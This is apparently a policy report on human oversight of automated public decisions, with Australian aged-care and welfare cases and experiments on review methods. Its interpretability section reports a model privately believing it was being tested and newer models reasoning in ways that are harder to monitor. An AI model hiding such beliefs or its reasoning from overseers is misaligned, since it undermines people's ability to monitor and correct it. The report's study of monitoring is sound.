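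Delay is a serious concern because people already wait a long time, first for an assessment and then for funding. About 113,150 people were waiting for an assessment in October 2025, according to ANAO. By the end of June 2026, everyone in the urgent category received funding within a month, while people with medium priority waited five or six months. If the tool gives medium priority to someone who should be in the urgent category, that person may wait at least four months longer than they should. But moving more people into the urgent category without adding places would lengthen the wait for everyone else.

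The Ombudsman published his report on the tool on 26 October 2026. According to EconoTimes, he found that the health department had administered the system unreasonably and had not complied with the two Robodebt recommendations. He said that without more transparency, the tool was a "technological black box". A year earlier, an official had written in an internal email that it was "not a black box model" and that independent experts could examine it. Both descriptions can be true, because the method is simple enough to explain but the Rules leave out the regression equations. The department published information about the funding algorithm on 6 October 2026, but the Ombudsman said it was not yet clear whether experts could use that information to reproduce people's results.

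The Ombudsman's report supports the complaint that people could neither understand nor correct the tool's results, but he did not test whether the clinical results were correct or establish how often they were wrong. Ageing Australia, which represents care providers, says it gave the government more than 150 examples of incorrect results, but these do not establish an error rate either. The department cited its 22,000 trial assessments and more than 200,000 later ones as evidence of development work. The Ombudsman replied that the trials and consultations had involved earlier versions of the tool and earlier laws.

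He recommended that parliament let delegates replace a result that is clinically inappropriate or not in the person's best interests. The department "noted" this and pointed to a narrower process for complex cases. In that process, someone can refer a result to an official called the System Governor, who may change it in "extenuating circumstances". The government expects to open the process in January 2027. An independent review of both algorithms should follow in the first half of that year.

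In November 2026 a Senate committee also called for immediate legislation to let assessors override the tool. *Australia Senate Demands Aged Care Algorithm Overhaul* (Yesil, 2026) says the committee's interim report blamed faulty scoring for severe delays and for forcing people into hospital or residential care too early. Yesil adds that an override alone would not fix the faults in the software.

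### Cancelled payments and an unused discretion

The Targeted Compliance Framework, introduced in 2018, requires job seekers to do things such as attend appointments and look for work. If they persistently fail to do so without a reasonable excuse, they can lose some or all of their income support. Services Australia and the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) run the framework.

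In 2022 parliament changed the law to give officials at Services Australia more discretion over whether to cancel a payment. An official could consider, for example, that someone had missed appointments while in hospital. But nobody updated the computer system to add a step for officials to decide, according to iTnews' *Job seekers had payments cancelled unlawfully by gov IT system*. The system cancelled payments automatically, so no official exercised the discretion.

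Green Left's *Ombudsman releases scathing report on ‘Robodebt 2.0’* (2025) reports 964 automatic cancellations of job seekers' payments between April 2022 and July 2024. The Commonwealth Ombudsman found in August 2025 that these cancellations were unlawful. He said in *Ombudsman uncovers adverse and systematic impacts of automation in TCF* (2025) that the effect on these people was likely to be "profound, if not catastrophic". His full report, *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework*, also mentions 45 job seekers whose payments the system cancelled under a different provision. The agencies paused those cancellations in September 2024.

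The agencies made 964 unlawful decisions, but the number of people who should have kept their payments may be smaller, because officials might have cancelled many of the payments anyway. If officials would have let three in ten people keep their payments, about 290 people lost their income only because nobody considered their cases.

The Ombudsman also found that DEWR's secretary had not set up a Digital Protections Framework, which the law had required since 2022. The agencies accepted all seven of his recommendations, which included preventing inappropriate automation and correcting errors quickly. A second report followed in December 2025. He had said it would examine whether the decisions were fair and reasonable, what part private employment service providers played, and whether the agencies had adequately compensated or otherwise helped the people affected.

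### Whether an override would be enough

The two cases need different remedies:

| | Aged-care assessments | Job seekers' payments |
|---|---|---|
| Could an official lawfully choose another result? | No, for ongoing home support | Yes, from 2022 |
| Did a person examine the case first? | Yes, sometimes for hours | No, the system cancelled payments automatically |
| What has to change first? | The law | The computer system and the office's procedure |

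Officials already had the legal power to decide differently, so an override would not have helped the job seekers. The system needed to stop before each cancellation and send the case to someone with the time and information to consider it. This would have added little work, because the 964 cancellations over 28 months come to about 34 a month, and at an hour each, one official could have handled a month's cases in about a week. The argument about sharing a fixed number of places does not apply either, because paying one eligible job seeker does not put another on a waiting list. Officials might still have treated similar excuses differently, but parliament had accepted that risk when it gave them discretion.

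An override could help more in aged care, because an assessor who has spent hours with Ruth knows things that the algorithm doesn't use, including that her daughter is leaving. Experiments on human review have rarely given reviewers such extra information. The Australian Physiotherapy Association's *APA welcomes Senate commitment to end automated decision-making in aged care* goes further and argues that only a clinician's assessment can accurately determine what help someone needs. Neither side has published a comparison that would test this claim.

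The department could run such a test by having two clinicians separately assess 400 randomly chosen people without seeing the tool's results. If the clinicians usually agreed with each other but not with the tool, that would be good evidence for letting assessors override it. If they disagreed with each other as often as with the tool, a broad override would mostly replace one uncertain judgement with another. The test would also show which groups the tool underestimates, so the department could correct the formula for people whose assessors would never have overridden the tool.

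The bill also appears to let assessors override the tool only when they think it has underestimated someone's needs. That protects people like Ruth from losing help, but every override adds to costs or moves someone up the queue. Letting assessors lower the tool's rating as well would be cheaper and more even-handed, though an older person might reasonably fear an assessor who could reduce their funding. Parliament could instead require written reasons and have a second clinician check a sample of increases, or it could fund the increases.

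The government's exceptional-circumstances route would keep costs and inconsistency down by limiting who can change a result. Whether the route is enough depends on the tool's error rate, which is missing. If the tool were wrong in 5% of 200,000 assessments a year, about 10,000 people would need a correction, or nearly 200 a week. A central official could hardly treat that many cases as exceptional, and people who didn't know about the route would still receive the wrong level.

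An auditor could have found the fault in the job seekers' system by comparing its rules with the 2022 law, without examining individual cases. After the Ombudsman's first report, DEWR released an independent review that, according to Austaxpolicy's *Final report targeted compliance framework assurance review*, examined whether the system's rules could be traced back to law and policy. Comparing the aged-care tool with the law might reveal no fault, because the law itself prescribes the criteria. Someone would have to reassess the people to find out whether those criteria give them the right help.

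## How far technical methods could widen what people can control

Some researchers think reviewers miss errors partly because they have poor tools. Jonas confirms the decision to refuse Ana after seeing an income of €1,400 and a matching entry in the tax register. Better software might show him that the entry is seven months old, or request a payslip from Ana before her file reaches him.

*Foundation Models for Oversight* (Steinhardt, 2026) proposes training an "oversight assistant", an AI system that would answer questions about how another AI system behaves, such as whether it treats people differently once it has inferred something about their identity. In July 2026 the assistant was still a research plan at Transluce, the organisation where Steinhardt works. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) argues that good interface design can help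 expert reviewers find errors and stay motivated.

An office could adopt simpler methods today. Researchers have tested several of them, with mixed results.

### Explanations of a result

An explanation shows the reviewer why the system reached its result. A fixed-rule program can list the rule and the figures it used. For a learned model, software can estimate how much each input raised or lowered the score, or a language model can write a short justification.

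Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, asked 240 people to judge whether used cars were overpriced. Everyone saw advice from the language model GPT-5.1, which was right for 75% of the cars. Half the participants also saw written explanations.

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Followed right advice | 69.9% | 74.6% |
| Overrode wrong advice | 40.0% | 37.7% |

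With explanations, the false override rate fell from 30.1% to 25.4%, while the catch rate hardly changed. Final accuracy rose from about 62% to 65%, still ten points below the accuracy of the advice alone. Explanations helped because people rejected good advice less often, and there was no sign that people got better at spotting bad advice.

The experiment also tested a second kind of transparency, showing some participants what the AI concluded from the photographs alone and from the technical details alone. When the two conclusions agreed, people followed the advice more often, although Mishra and colleagues had chosen the cars so that agreement was no guide to whether the advice was right. When they conflicted, people decided much as they would have without seeing them. Overall, this display reduced the catch rate from 41.9% to 35.8%.

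The income figures in Ana's file also match only because the form took her income from the tax register. A screen that showed Jonas two matching figures would make the refusal look better supported than it is. Mishra and colleagues suggest showing the separate conclusions only when they conflict, and telling people what a conflict means for the system's reliability.

Other recent experiments have had different results on how much harm explanations do. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), explanations made people rely on the AI more, largely in cases where it was wrong. In *Show me the evidence* (2026), a fact-checking study, explanations that pointed to specific evidence did not make people follow wrong advice more often. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) found that the type of explanation did not affect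 over-reliance, but some participants said they had found errors by comparing the explanation with the evidence.

The effort of checking may explain some of these differences. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites five studies with 731 participants in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than solving the task alone. "Refused because €1,400 exceeds €1,200" is easy to read but gives Jonas nothing to check it against. A note that the register entry dates from before the summer, with a button that requests a payslip, would make the €1,400 easier to check.

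The form of the advice also matters. In *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*, 438 clinicians and 516 non-experts decided whether to send medical or police help to people in mental health crises. Without AI, their decisions were unbiased. When a biased system recommended what to do, they chose the police more often for African-American and Muslim men. When the same system only flagged a feature of the case, their decisions stayed unbiased. A benefits program could similarly show "income record may be out of date" instead of "refuse".

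An explanation could also warn reviewers about bias in a recommendation. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* tested such warnings on 48 people making parole decisions. A random number generator produced the bias figures, so the experiment can show how people respond to a warning but not whether software can give an accurate one.

### What would have changed the result

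A counterfactual explanation describes a small change in the inputs, found by software, that would have led to a different result. Ana's notice might read, "We would have granted your claim if your monthly income had been below €1,200."

Such statements can give a single value or a range. *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026) found that ranges helped people understand a price-predicting model better than single values or lists of important factors. But by the third round, people who saw ranges also chose to rely on the AI significantly more often than a control group. In trials where the researchers hid part of the information, every group relied on the AI more than half the time.

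A counterfactual explanation is more useful to Ana than to Jonas. She knows that she earns €900, so she can work out from the explanation what went wrong and what to send. Jonas already knew that income mattered, and he can't tell from the explanation that the figure is wrong.

Counterfactual explanations also work less well for a learned model with dozens of inputs, because many different changes could reverse the result. "You would have scored lower if you had lived at your address for two more years" may be true, but it won't help someone whose problem is an incorrect income record. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) therefore suggests giving people a caseworker to help them work out which facts about their lives to ask about. It cautions against treating counterfactual explanations as a cheap solution on their own. An office that adopted them to save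 staff time might need more staff.

### Deciding before seeing the machine's answer

An office can also have officials record their own judgement before the system's result appears, as the Dutch regulator suggests.

*AI Watchdog* reports that, in one-off decisions, withholding advice or making people commit to an answer first has reduced automation bias more reliably than explanations have. But three interventions of this general type failed among 373 people who assessed psychiatric patients' risk of violence. They were particularly ineffective for participants who did not enjoy effortful thinking.

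People may also use advice poorly after committing to an answer. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants got 37.0% of answers right alone, 49.8% after they saw the AI's prediction and 48.8% after they also saw an explanation. The researchers had told them the AI was right about 76% of the time. The explanation made participants more confident but not more accurate.

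*Human-AI Collaboration in Accounting Judgment* (2026) warns that compulsory checks can use up scarce time, become a formality or make people hold more firmly to a mistaken first view. Jonas, for example, could type "refuse" in every file, knowing that the program will supply its own answer a second later.

*Beyond AI advice* (2026) examines having a person and an AI decide separately, so that the outcome doesn't depend on how the person reacts to the AI's advice. If the two agree, their answer stands, and if they disagree, a second person breaks the tie. This arrangement used correct AI answers more often than giving people advice did, because people who initially disagreed with correct advice often didn't adopt it.

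Its success depends on the person and the software making different mistakes. Suppose a program gets 500 of 10,000 yes-or-no claims wrong, and officials get 10% wrong independently of the program. The first official and the program would agree on the wrong answer in 50 cases. They would disagree in 1,400 cases, which would go to a second official, who would get 140 of them wrong. The office would end up with 190 errors instead of 500.

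Now suppose that 400 of the program's errors come from the outdated register, and that both officials use the same register and so repeat all 400. With the same 10% error rate in the remaining cases, the final total would be 514, slightly more than if the program had decided alone. So for people like Ana, asking for a payslip matters more than the order in which the answers appear.

A record of officials' first judgements would still show how often a system changes their minds. The EDPS cites an audit that found Spanish police followed VioGén, a system that rates the risk of domestic violence, in 95% of cases. That figure alone cannot show how often VioGén changed officers' minds.

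### Sending the least certain cases to people

Selective referral reserves reviewers' time for the cases that seem most doubtful. The office sets a minimum confidence level, and a person reviews any case where the model's confidence in its result is lower.

Suppose a system makes 100,000 decisions and gets 5,000 wrong. The office refers the least certain 20%, which contain 3,000 of the errors, to human reviewers. The reviewers catch 70% of those errors and wrongly change 2% of the correct decisions they see.

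| | Referred to people | Not referred | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions | 20,000 | 80,000 | 100,000 |
| Errors before review | 3,000 | 2,000 | 5,000 |
| Errors corrected | 2,100 | 0 | 2,100 |
| Errors introduced | 340 | 0 | 340 |
| Errors remaining | 1,240 | 2,000 | 3,240 |

Referral reduces the errors by about a third. At the same rates, reviewing all 100,000 decisions would take five times as long and leave slightly more errors (3,400). The system gets about 97.5% of the 80,000 unreferred decisions right, so reviewers would correct 1,400 errors there but introduce 1,560.

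However, nobody sees those 80,000 decisions before they take effect, so they are fully automated. A public body would normally need a law authorising them, even though its officials carefully review the other 20,000. The 2,000 people with wrong results among the 80,000 would have to object or hope that an auditor selects their file.

Reviewers may prefer this arrangement to checking everything. Faas and colleagues gave small groups of psychologists and computer scientists 20 minutes to check an AI's grading of two exercises with 41 answers each, or about 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They felt better about approaches such as focusing on borderline answers or the AI's known weaknesses.

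The method fails if the system is confident about its mistakes. In *Beyond accuracy*, Yorke (2026) had the language model GPT-4o sort 1,200 questions to British prime ministers into 21 policy topics, using eight reasonable set-ups. Accuracy, measured against labels from human coders, ranged only from 68.2% to 70.3%. Yorke's referral rule flagged every answer with a score below 0.99, which was 41.0% of answers in one set-up and 0.9% in another.

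Under the default set-up, the rule worked fairly well. It flagged 36% of the answers, including about two-thirds of those that differed from the human coders' labels. When the model reasoned step by step before answering, the rule flagged almost no answers, and the unflagged answers were hardly more accurate than the whole set. This may be partly because the software could take the score from a point in the text before the model's final answer. An office that bought such a system could easily make the same mistake and assume that few cases needed human review.

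An office could instead refer a case to a reviewer when several set-ups disagree about it. In Yorke's test, this would have sent about 24% of the questions to reviewers. But they would not have seen 191 questions on which all eight set-ups gave the same answer and the human coders gave a different one. Those questions made up about half of the default set-up's disagreements with the coders. The coders may have been wrong about some of them, because a question can concern more than one topic.

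Referring low-confidence cases to an official would not help Ana either, because €1,400 is clearly above the €1,200 limit. Even referring everyone within €100 of the limit would not include her. A better trigger would be the age of the register entry or a recent change in working hours. The EDPS similarly wants welfare systems to alert an official when income records conflict or someone reports undocumented hardship, but it warns agencies not to assume that software will recognise every unusual case.

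The office should therefore also send reviewers a random sample of the confident decisions. In the worked example, a sample of 400 from the 80,000 should contain about ten errors. If the reviewers found 30, the system would be much less reliable when confident than the office had thought.

### Planted errors and the catch rate

The 70% catch rate in that example is an assumption. An office can measure its own rate by planting errors, as the Dutch regulator and the EDPS recommend.

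Suppose the office plants 100 wrong refusals over several weeks and reviewers correct 30. The estimated catch rate is 30%, but with another 100 files they might have corrected 25 or 36. The 95% interval, a standard measure of this uncertainty, runs from about 22% to 40%, so even 100 files would be enough to show that the assumed 70% was far too high. In the referral example, a catch rate in that range would leave between 4,140 and 4,680 errors, compared with the 3,240 that the office expected.

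A larger test gives a more precise estimate. If reviewers caught 120 of 400 planted errors, the interval would narrow to about 26% to 35%. Small tests are too imprecise to judge individual reviewers. If Jonas caught three of ten, his true rate could plausibly be from 11% to 60%, so his manager shouldn't judge him on that result.

The office can measure the false override rate in the same way by planting files that it has confirmed are right.

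The interval accounts only for chance variation in the sample, not for differences between planted errors and real ones. If the office plants refusals with €9,000 typed in place of €900, reviewers may catch nearly all of them and still miss outdated incomes. A realistic test for Ana's problem would use a plausible register entry and no payslip in the file. Reviewers would pass only if they asked for a payslip, so a colleague would have to play the claimant and send one. The office would also have to make sure that no planted file led to a real notice or payment.

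Planting made-up cases works poorly where nobody knows the right answer. For example, the office can make up a claimant whose payslip shows €900, but not one whose true risk of future fraud is 70%.

Planted errors also give reviewers a regular reason to look. If one file in 1,000 contained a real error, Jonas would get one only about every 17 working days, but the office could plant one every day.

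### Language models that check the file

A language model can read documents that a fixed-rule program cannot, such as an employer's letter about reduced hours. It could compare these documents with the register and give the reviewer a list of discrepancies, each with a link to the relevant page.

The main benefit would be saving time. If software had already requested the payslips and marked any differences, a proper check of each of Jonas's 20 daily refusals might take three minutes instead of 15. His total work would fall from 700 minutes a day to 460, which is still 40 minutes more than he has, but he could properly check nearly every file.

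The software should run automatically, because nothing about Ana's refusal looks wrong to Jonas and he therefore has no reason to request a check. *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows* (2026) describes an experiment in which an AI flagged invalid course choices that a student adviser had missed. In some versions the AI checked automatically, and in others the adviser had to request the check.

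However, language models can be inconsistent. Yorke ran the default set-up five times without changing anything, and 5.4% of the questions received a different label at least once. Models newer than GPT-4o may be more consistent, but an office should still repeat its own checks on a sample of files before relying on them.

A checker may also rely too heavily on other software. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) tests whether language models that look for security flaws in code depend too much on another program's assurances. A benefits checker with this fault would accept "income matches tax register" without checking further. The paper also tries remedies that psychologists developed for people, such as making the model commit to its own finding before it sees the other program's.

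Jonas may also defer to the checker, even a good one, and stop reading when it shows "no discrepancy found". Or he may ignore it when it is right, as caseworkers in Los Angeles did with a fifth of a chatbot's nearly perfect suggestions. The office should therefore plant some errors that the checker misses and some that it flags, and measure how many remain after both the checker and Jonas have reviewed the cases.

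### What people can read inside a learned model

An analyst can read a decision tree or a short scoring formula directly. The EDPS notes that many scholars prefer such models for high-stakes decisions. Large language models are much harder to understand. If an office uses one to assess letters or draft reasons, people can look for clues in the model's internal activity and in the reasoning it writes out before answering.

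A language model's internal activity consists of long lists of numbers called activations. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues trained one language model to describe these numbers in words and another to rebuild the numbers from the description (*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, 2026). If the second model rebuilds them accurately, the description must have kept much of the information.

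The descriptions revealed facts about users that a model could infer from context, such as their gender or occupation. They also showed that Claude Opus 4.6, an AI model from Anthropic, sometimes believed it was being tested without saying so. An agency might use the method to check whether a model had inferred a claimant's ethnic origin from a letter. Finding such an inference would not prove that it affected the decision, because a model can represent a fact without using it. The training also did not directly reward truthful descriptions, so the researchers confirmed their case studies with other methods.

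Access is another limit. An agency that rents a model over the internet usually cannot see its activations, but the researchers released versions of their tool for popular open models, which an agency could run on its own computers.

Nobody can yet fully explain how a large model reaches an answer. Lindsey (2026) explained in *Interpretability team priorities update* on 3 December that Anthropic's team had shifted away from fully explaining models and towards safety work that could produce results within 18 months. Anthropic already bases some of its monitoring on tools that translate activations into text, but the team does not consider them reliable enough to be the main defence. Smith and colleagues had announced a similar change at Google DeepMind a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

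Written reasoning is easier to read, but it may not reflect how the model reached its answer. Researchers test this by cutting the reasoning short, inserting a mistake or rewording it, then checking whether the answer changes. If it never does, the answer probably did not depend on the reasoning. *Lie to Me* (2026), which reviews this work, cites a comparison in which three models trained to reason at length gave substantially more accurate accounts of what had influenced their answers than ordinary models did.

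Reasons can also be true but incomplete. A model might correctly list Ana's income and rent but leave out the deciding factor, her postcode. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) therefore separates whether the written reasoning reflects the real process from whether a monitor can use it to detect problems. According to *Reasoning Theater* (2026), predicting when a model's reasoning will be misleading is still difficult.

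Developers publish only part of the evidence an agency would need. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) found that no leading developer reports a comprehensive set of tests on whether a model's written reasoning is genuine. Anthropic and OpenAI report some tests but use different methods, while Google DeepMind does not report such tests systematically in its safety framework reports. Outside researchers have compared 18 leading models, which suggests independent testing is possible.

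The problem may be getting worse. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. As of late 2026, an official can treat a model's stated reasons as leads to check, but not as proof of why it reached its result.

An agency can sometimes test a model without looking inside it. It could copy 500 case files, change only the postcode and run both versions. If the results differ more often than they do when the same file is run twice, the postcode affected them, whatever reasons appear in the model's output. This method tests only the factors that someone thinks to change. Tools that read the model's internal activations might reveal others.

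### When the system improves as well

Better tools for checking automated systems may not give people more control if those systems improve just as fast. The remaining errors would be rarer and perhaps harder to see.

In the referral example, suppose developers cut the system's errors from 5,000 to 1,000, mostly by fixing the doubtful cases. The least certain 20% of cases would then contain only 300 errors. The same reviewers would correct 210 of these but introduce 394 new ones, leaving the office with 1,184 errors, compared with 1,000 without review.

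The office could respond by referring fewer cases. If the least certain 2% contained 200 errors, the reviewers would correct 140 and introduce 36, leaving 896 errors overall. Review would still reduce errors, but people would see only 2,000 of the 100,000 decisions. More accurate systems therefore tend to shift human work from individual files to testing, sampling and hearing objections.

Rare errors aren't always subtle, though. Even with a better program, the tax register would still be out of date, and Ana's payslip would show the mistake as clearly as before. The objection is more serious for predictions, because officials can't yet check them against what happens, and for language models whose written reasoning is becoming less informative. In those cases, people may need better tools just to keep the control they have now.

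### What tools cannot supply

These methods mostly provide information and time. A reviewer also needs the authority to change a result and a reason to use it.

Software cannot grant legal authority. An Australian aged-care assessor could have a perfect explanation of the funding algorithm and still be unable to change the level it sets. Even officials who have that authority may find it hard to use. According to the EDPS, local managers in some Polish job centres discouraged or prohibited overrides because they feared scrutiny from higher authorities.

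Management also sets incentives. The EDPS reports that many employees on Australia's Robodebt scheme processed debt notices without proper review, partly because their targets rewarded the number of notices. Better explanations would have done little to help employees who had no time to read them.

Tools can make the right choice easier. If only overrides require a written justification, software could draft it for Jonas. His manager could plant errors in some files to measure how accurately he reviews them, and reward accuracy as well as speed. But the manager would have to choose to do that, and could just as easily use the time the software saves to raise Jonas's quota from 60 files a day to 90.

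## What a ban would change in practice

Under a ban on fully automated decisions, an agency would need an official to spend time on every case. Whether that official has any control over the decision would depend largely on how much time the agency can give them.

Suppose an agency makes one million decisions a year, and each full-time official works 1,600 hours. At ten minutes per decision, the agency needs about 167,000 hours of work, or 104 officials. At two minutes, it needs 21 officials. If software may grant claims by itself and officials spend ten minutes on each of the 15% that would end in refusal, the agency needs 16 officials.

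The Finnish Tax Administration estimated in 2023 that without automation it would need about 2,000 more full-time workers. They would cost at least €110 million a year, or €55,000 each. At that rate, 104 officials would cost €5.7 million a year and 21 would cost €1.2 million.

Suppose parliament bans fully automated decisions but pays for only 21 officials. If they spend ten minutes on each file, they complete about 200,000 decisions in the first year and leave 800,000 people waiting. The last person in the queue would wait another four years. Managers can't accept this, and if the ban sets no standard for the review, they can set a target of two minutes instead, even if nobody intends to evade the law. Everyone then gets a decision on time, and the agency can report that an official took part in each one.

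Two minutes is long enough to compare the income in Ana's file with the limit, but not to ask her for a payslip.

### Five rules compared

An absolute ban and a duty to review every case both put a person into every decision. In the comparison below, however, the ban only forbids software to decide alone, and its funding covers two minutes of staff time per case. The duty sets a standard of ten minutes per case, with funding to meet it.

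Suppose the program gets 20,000 of the million decisions wrong, refusing 10,000 people who qualify and paying 10,000 who do not. Officials who have ten minutes per case correct 60% of the errors they see and wrongly change 0.5% of the right results. With two minutes, they correct 10% and wrongly change 0.1%. Selective referral sends them the 100,000 least certain cases, half of which are refusals. These cases contain 8,000 errors, split evenly between refusals and grants. Under review on request, one in ten refused people objects. Officials spend half an hour on each objection, correct 90% of the wrongful refusals they review and wrongly reverse 0.5% of the right ones.

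| Rule | Officials needed | People wrongly refused | People wrongly paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute ban, two minutes per case | 21 | 9,840 | 9,140 |
| Required ten-minute review of every case | 104 | 8,200 | 4,700 |
| Ban on automated refusals only | 16 | 4,000 | 10,700 |
| Selective referral | 10 | 7,830 | 7,830 |
| Full automation, review on request | 5 | 9,100 | 10,070 |

With these invented rates, reviewing every case leaves twice as many people wrongly refused as reviewing only the refusals, because officials who check 840,000 correct grants will wrongly change some of them to refusals (4,200 in this example). The agency could prevent much of this harm by having a second official confirm any such change. Even then, the 88 extra officials would mostly stop mistaken payments, which may be worth doing but is not why people usually want a ban.

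If the agency could afford 104 officials, it could instead spend more than an hour on each of the 150,000 refusals, long enough to request a payslip and telephone the claimant. The advantage shrinks as refusals become more common, because each additional 10% of claims refused requires another ten officials, at ten minutes per refusal.

The rules also differ in ways that the error counts leave out:

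| Rule | Delay | Who answers for the result | How the person is treated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute ban, two minutes per case | Short | An official who had little influence on it | May wrongly believe that someone considered the case |
| Required ten-minute review of every case | Short with enough staff, years without | An official who examined the file | Someone considers every case, even undisputed ones |
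| Ban on automated refusals only | None for grants; refusals wait | An official for refusals, the agency for grants | Someone considers the case before any refusal |
| Selective referral | Only referred cases wait | Largely whoever set the threshold | Depends on how confident the software is |
| Full automation, review on request | None at first; corrections wait | The agency, then the reviewing official | Someone listens to those who object |

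Finnish Customs applies something close to a ban on automated refusals. It issued about 13.7 million decisions in 2024, and software made about 98% of them. With a few exceptions, the software decides only when the agency accepts what the customer declared or requested. Otherwise an official hears the customer and then decides. Officials also check some routine cases, chosen by risk or at random. Spending ten minutes on each of the 13.4 million automated decisions would take about 1,400 more officials.

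Finnish Customs has extended the rule to complaints. Since January 2024, software has been able to grant a request for review that contains a new claim or new evidence, but only an official can reject one. This arrangement may suit customs better than benefits, since nearly all customs declarations are acceptable.

Finnish law does not require agencies to make this choice. The Legal Register Centre's *Automated decision-making* describes automated negative decisions, which people can challenge through an administrative review. The European Commission once suggested that the human role should depend on the subject of the decision. According to Lazcoz and de Hert, its 2020 White Paper on AI gave refusing social security as an example of a decision that only a human might make. The paper suggested that AI could refuse a credit card application if a human could review the refusal afterwards.

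A legal right to have a person review a decision does not guarantee a quick answer. The Finnish Tax Administration received about 135,000 claims for adjustment, which are objections to tax decisions, in 2022. It processed half of its claims within six months, up from 22% the year before. Some of these claims probably concerned decisions made by officials rather than automated ones, and the agency partly blamed new software for its backlog.

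The University of Helsinki's *Digital administration turns citizens into quality controllers* criticises Finnish public bodies for developing automated decisions without the citizens' perspective or critical debate. The criticism in its title applies particularly to review on request, because recipients have to find the errors themselves. Lazcoz and de Hert, citing Binns, note that recipients also have no reason to report errors in their favour. In the example, review on request therefore leaves the 10,000 mistaken payments uncorrected.

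### Signatures, queues and lapsed claims

The EU's 1995 data protection directive contained a ban much like Article 22 of the GDPR. Lazcoz and de Hert describe the earlier ban as rarely enforced, poorly understood and easy to get around. Some scholars took a 2014 German judgment about SCHUFA's credit scores to mean that even nominal human involvement would be enough to avoid it.

Regulators and courts gradually closed this gap. The Amsterdam District Court, for example, applied the 2018 guidelines' test of meaningful involvement in cases about the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola. Since the EU court's SCHUFA ruling in 2023, an agency can't safely argue that a decisive score is only preparation for a decision.

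A ban could still move the real decision to a less visible stage of the process. Suppose a program never refuses anyone but puts low-scoring claims in an eight-month queue, and many of those claimants give up. The British Home Office similarly defended its visa tool by saying that the tool only allocated applications. A court might find that an eight-month wait affects someone as significantly as a refusal, but the claimant would first have to find out why the wait was so long.

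A ban on automated refusals has a weakness, because software can end a claim without refusing it. Finnish Customs lets software close a case when the customer does nothing before a deadline. The customer cannot ask for a review of that decision but can submit a new declaration. This is reasonable for an abandoned customs form. In a benefits office, the same exception could let software ask Ana for documents and close her claim two weeks later when she hasn't replied because she is in hospital. To prevent this, lawmakers would have to count as a refusal any decision that leaves someone without what they applied for.

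Bans also do not change the choices people make before any case arrives. In *Automated Administrative Decisions and Due Process*, Ferrari Zumbini compares several countries and finds that agencies increasingly exercise their discretion when they design the algorithm. If designers decide that two adults at one address count as a couple, an official who later approves each result may never revisit that choice. She argues that the old division between bound and discretionary decisions is no longer enough, and proposes distinguishing human, automated and hybrid decisions. The hybrid category would at least stop an agency from citing its officials' involvement as proof that a decision was human.

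A right can also go unused. Ferrari Zumbini reports that China has let people reject solely automated decisions since 2021, in terms similar to the GDPR's. She considers these protections theoretical so far because no citizen has obtained information in court about an algorithm that a public authority used.

### Who would check that review is meaningful

A ban could define meaningful review in detail, for instance by requiring that the reviewer have evidence from outside the system, enough time and the power to change the result. Signing off on a decision after two minutes would then be clearly unlawful. But Ana would see the same letter whether or not the review met that standard, so someone with access to the agency's records would have to check.

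An auditor could start with the number of officials and the number of cases, which most agencies already have. If 21 officials handle a million cases a year, they cannot spend more than about two minutes on each, whatever the manual requires. This check takes an afternoon and needs no access to the algorithm. It can show that a proper review was impossible, but not that one took place. An agency with 104 officials for the same caseload might have them spend most of their time on other work, so the auditor would also need to plant errors and re-examine confirmed files.

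Lazcoz and de Hert would place the burden of proof on the agency. They treat human intervention less as an individual right than as a procedure, and the organisation must be able to show that it works through the impact assessments the GDPR already requires. This makes sense because the agency holds the evidence. But an agency assessing itself has an obvious interest in a favourable result, so a regulator would need to check at least some of these assessments.

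Regulators can act if they have the staff and the will. In 2021, Italy's data protection authority fined the delivery platform Foodinho €2.6 million over the algorithms that managed its riders. It found, among other things, that the company lacked the safeguards that Article 22 requires for automated decisions. Outside groups can also help. In September 2025, Spain's Supreme Court ruled that the non-profit Civio could see the source code of BOSCO, a program that determines who qualifies for a social subsidy. Such groups can find a wrong rule by reading the code, but they cannot learn from it how long an official looked at a file.

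The penalty matters as much as the definition. If the only consequence of a token review is a critical report, an agency short of money will probably risk it. If every refusual without a proper review became invalid, and the agency had to pay the claimant until it decided again, two-minute reviews could cost more than they saved. Managers would then have a reason to ask for more staff, or to stop asking officials to review cases that don't need it.

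Even strict enforcement would guarantee only that officials could influence the result. In the example, officials who spent a full ten minutes still missed 40% of the errors. Lawmakers who want fewer wrong decisions would also have to require measurement of the share of errors that officials catch.

### Whether people feel more fairly treated

Some supporters of a ban hope people will feel more fairly treated if a human makes the decision. The experiments partly confirm this, but the effect depends on what people believe the human does.

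In *Towards Effective Human Intervention in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, Yurrita, Verma and colleagues (2025) asked 223 people to judge how a city detects illegal holiday rentals. In one version, an AI system examined a property and the result triggered a warning letter. In the other, the AI flagged the property and a civil servant used their own judgement to decide whether to send the letter. Participants rated the version with the civil servant higher on ability and integrity, and about 1.25 points fairer on a seven-point scale.

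They also rated the city as more benevolent when an official was involved, but still gave it a negative score, −0.49 on a scale from −3 to 3, compared with −1.68 for the AI alone. Two earlier studies found no significant difference in fairness when a person merely supervised the AI. Yurrita and colleagues suggest that their result may differ because the civil servant in their study made the decision.

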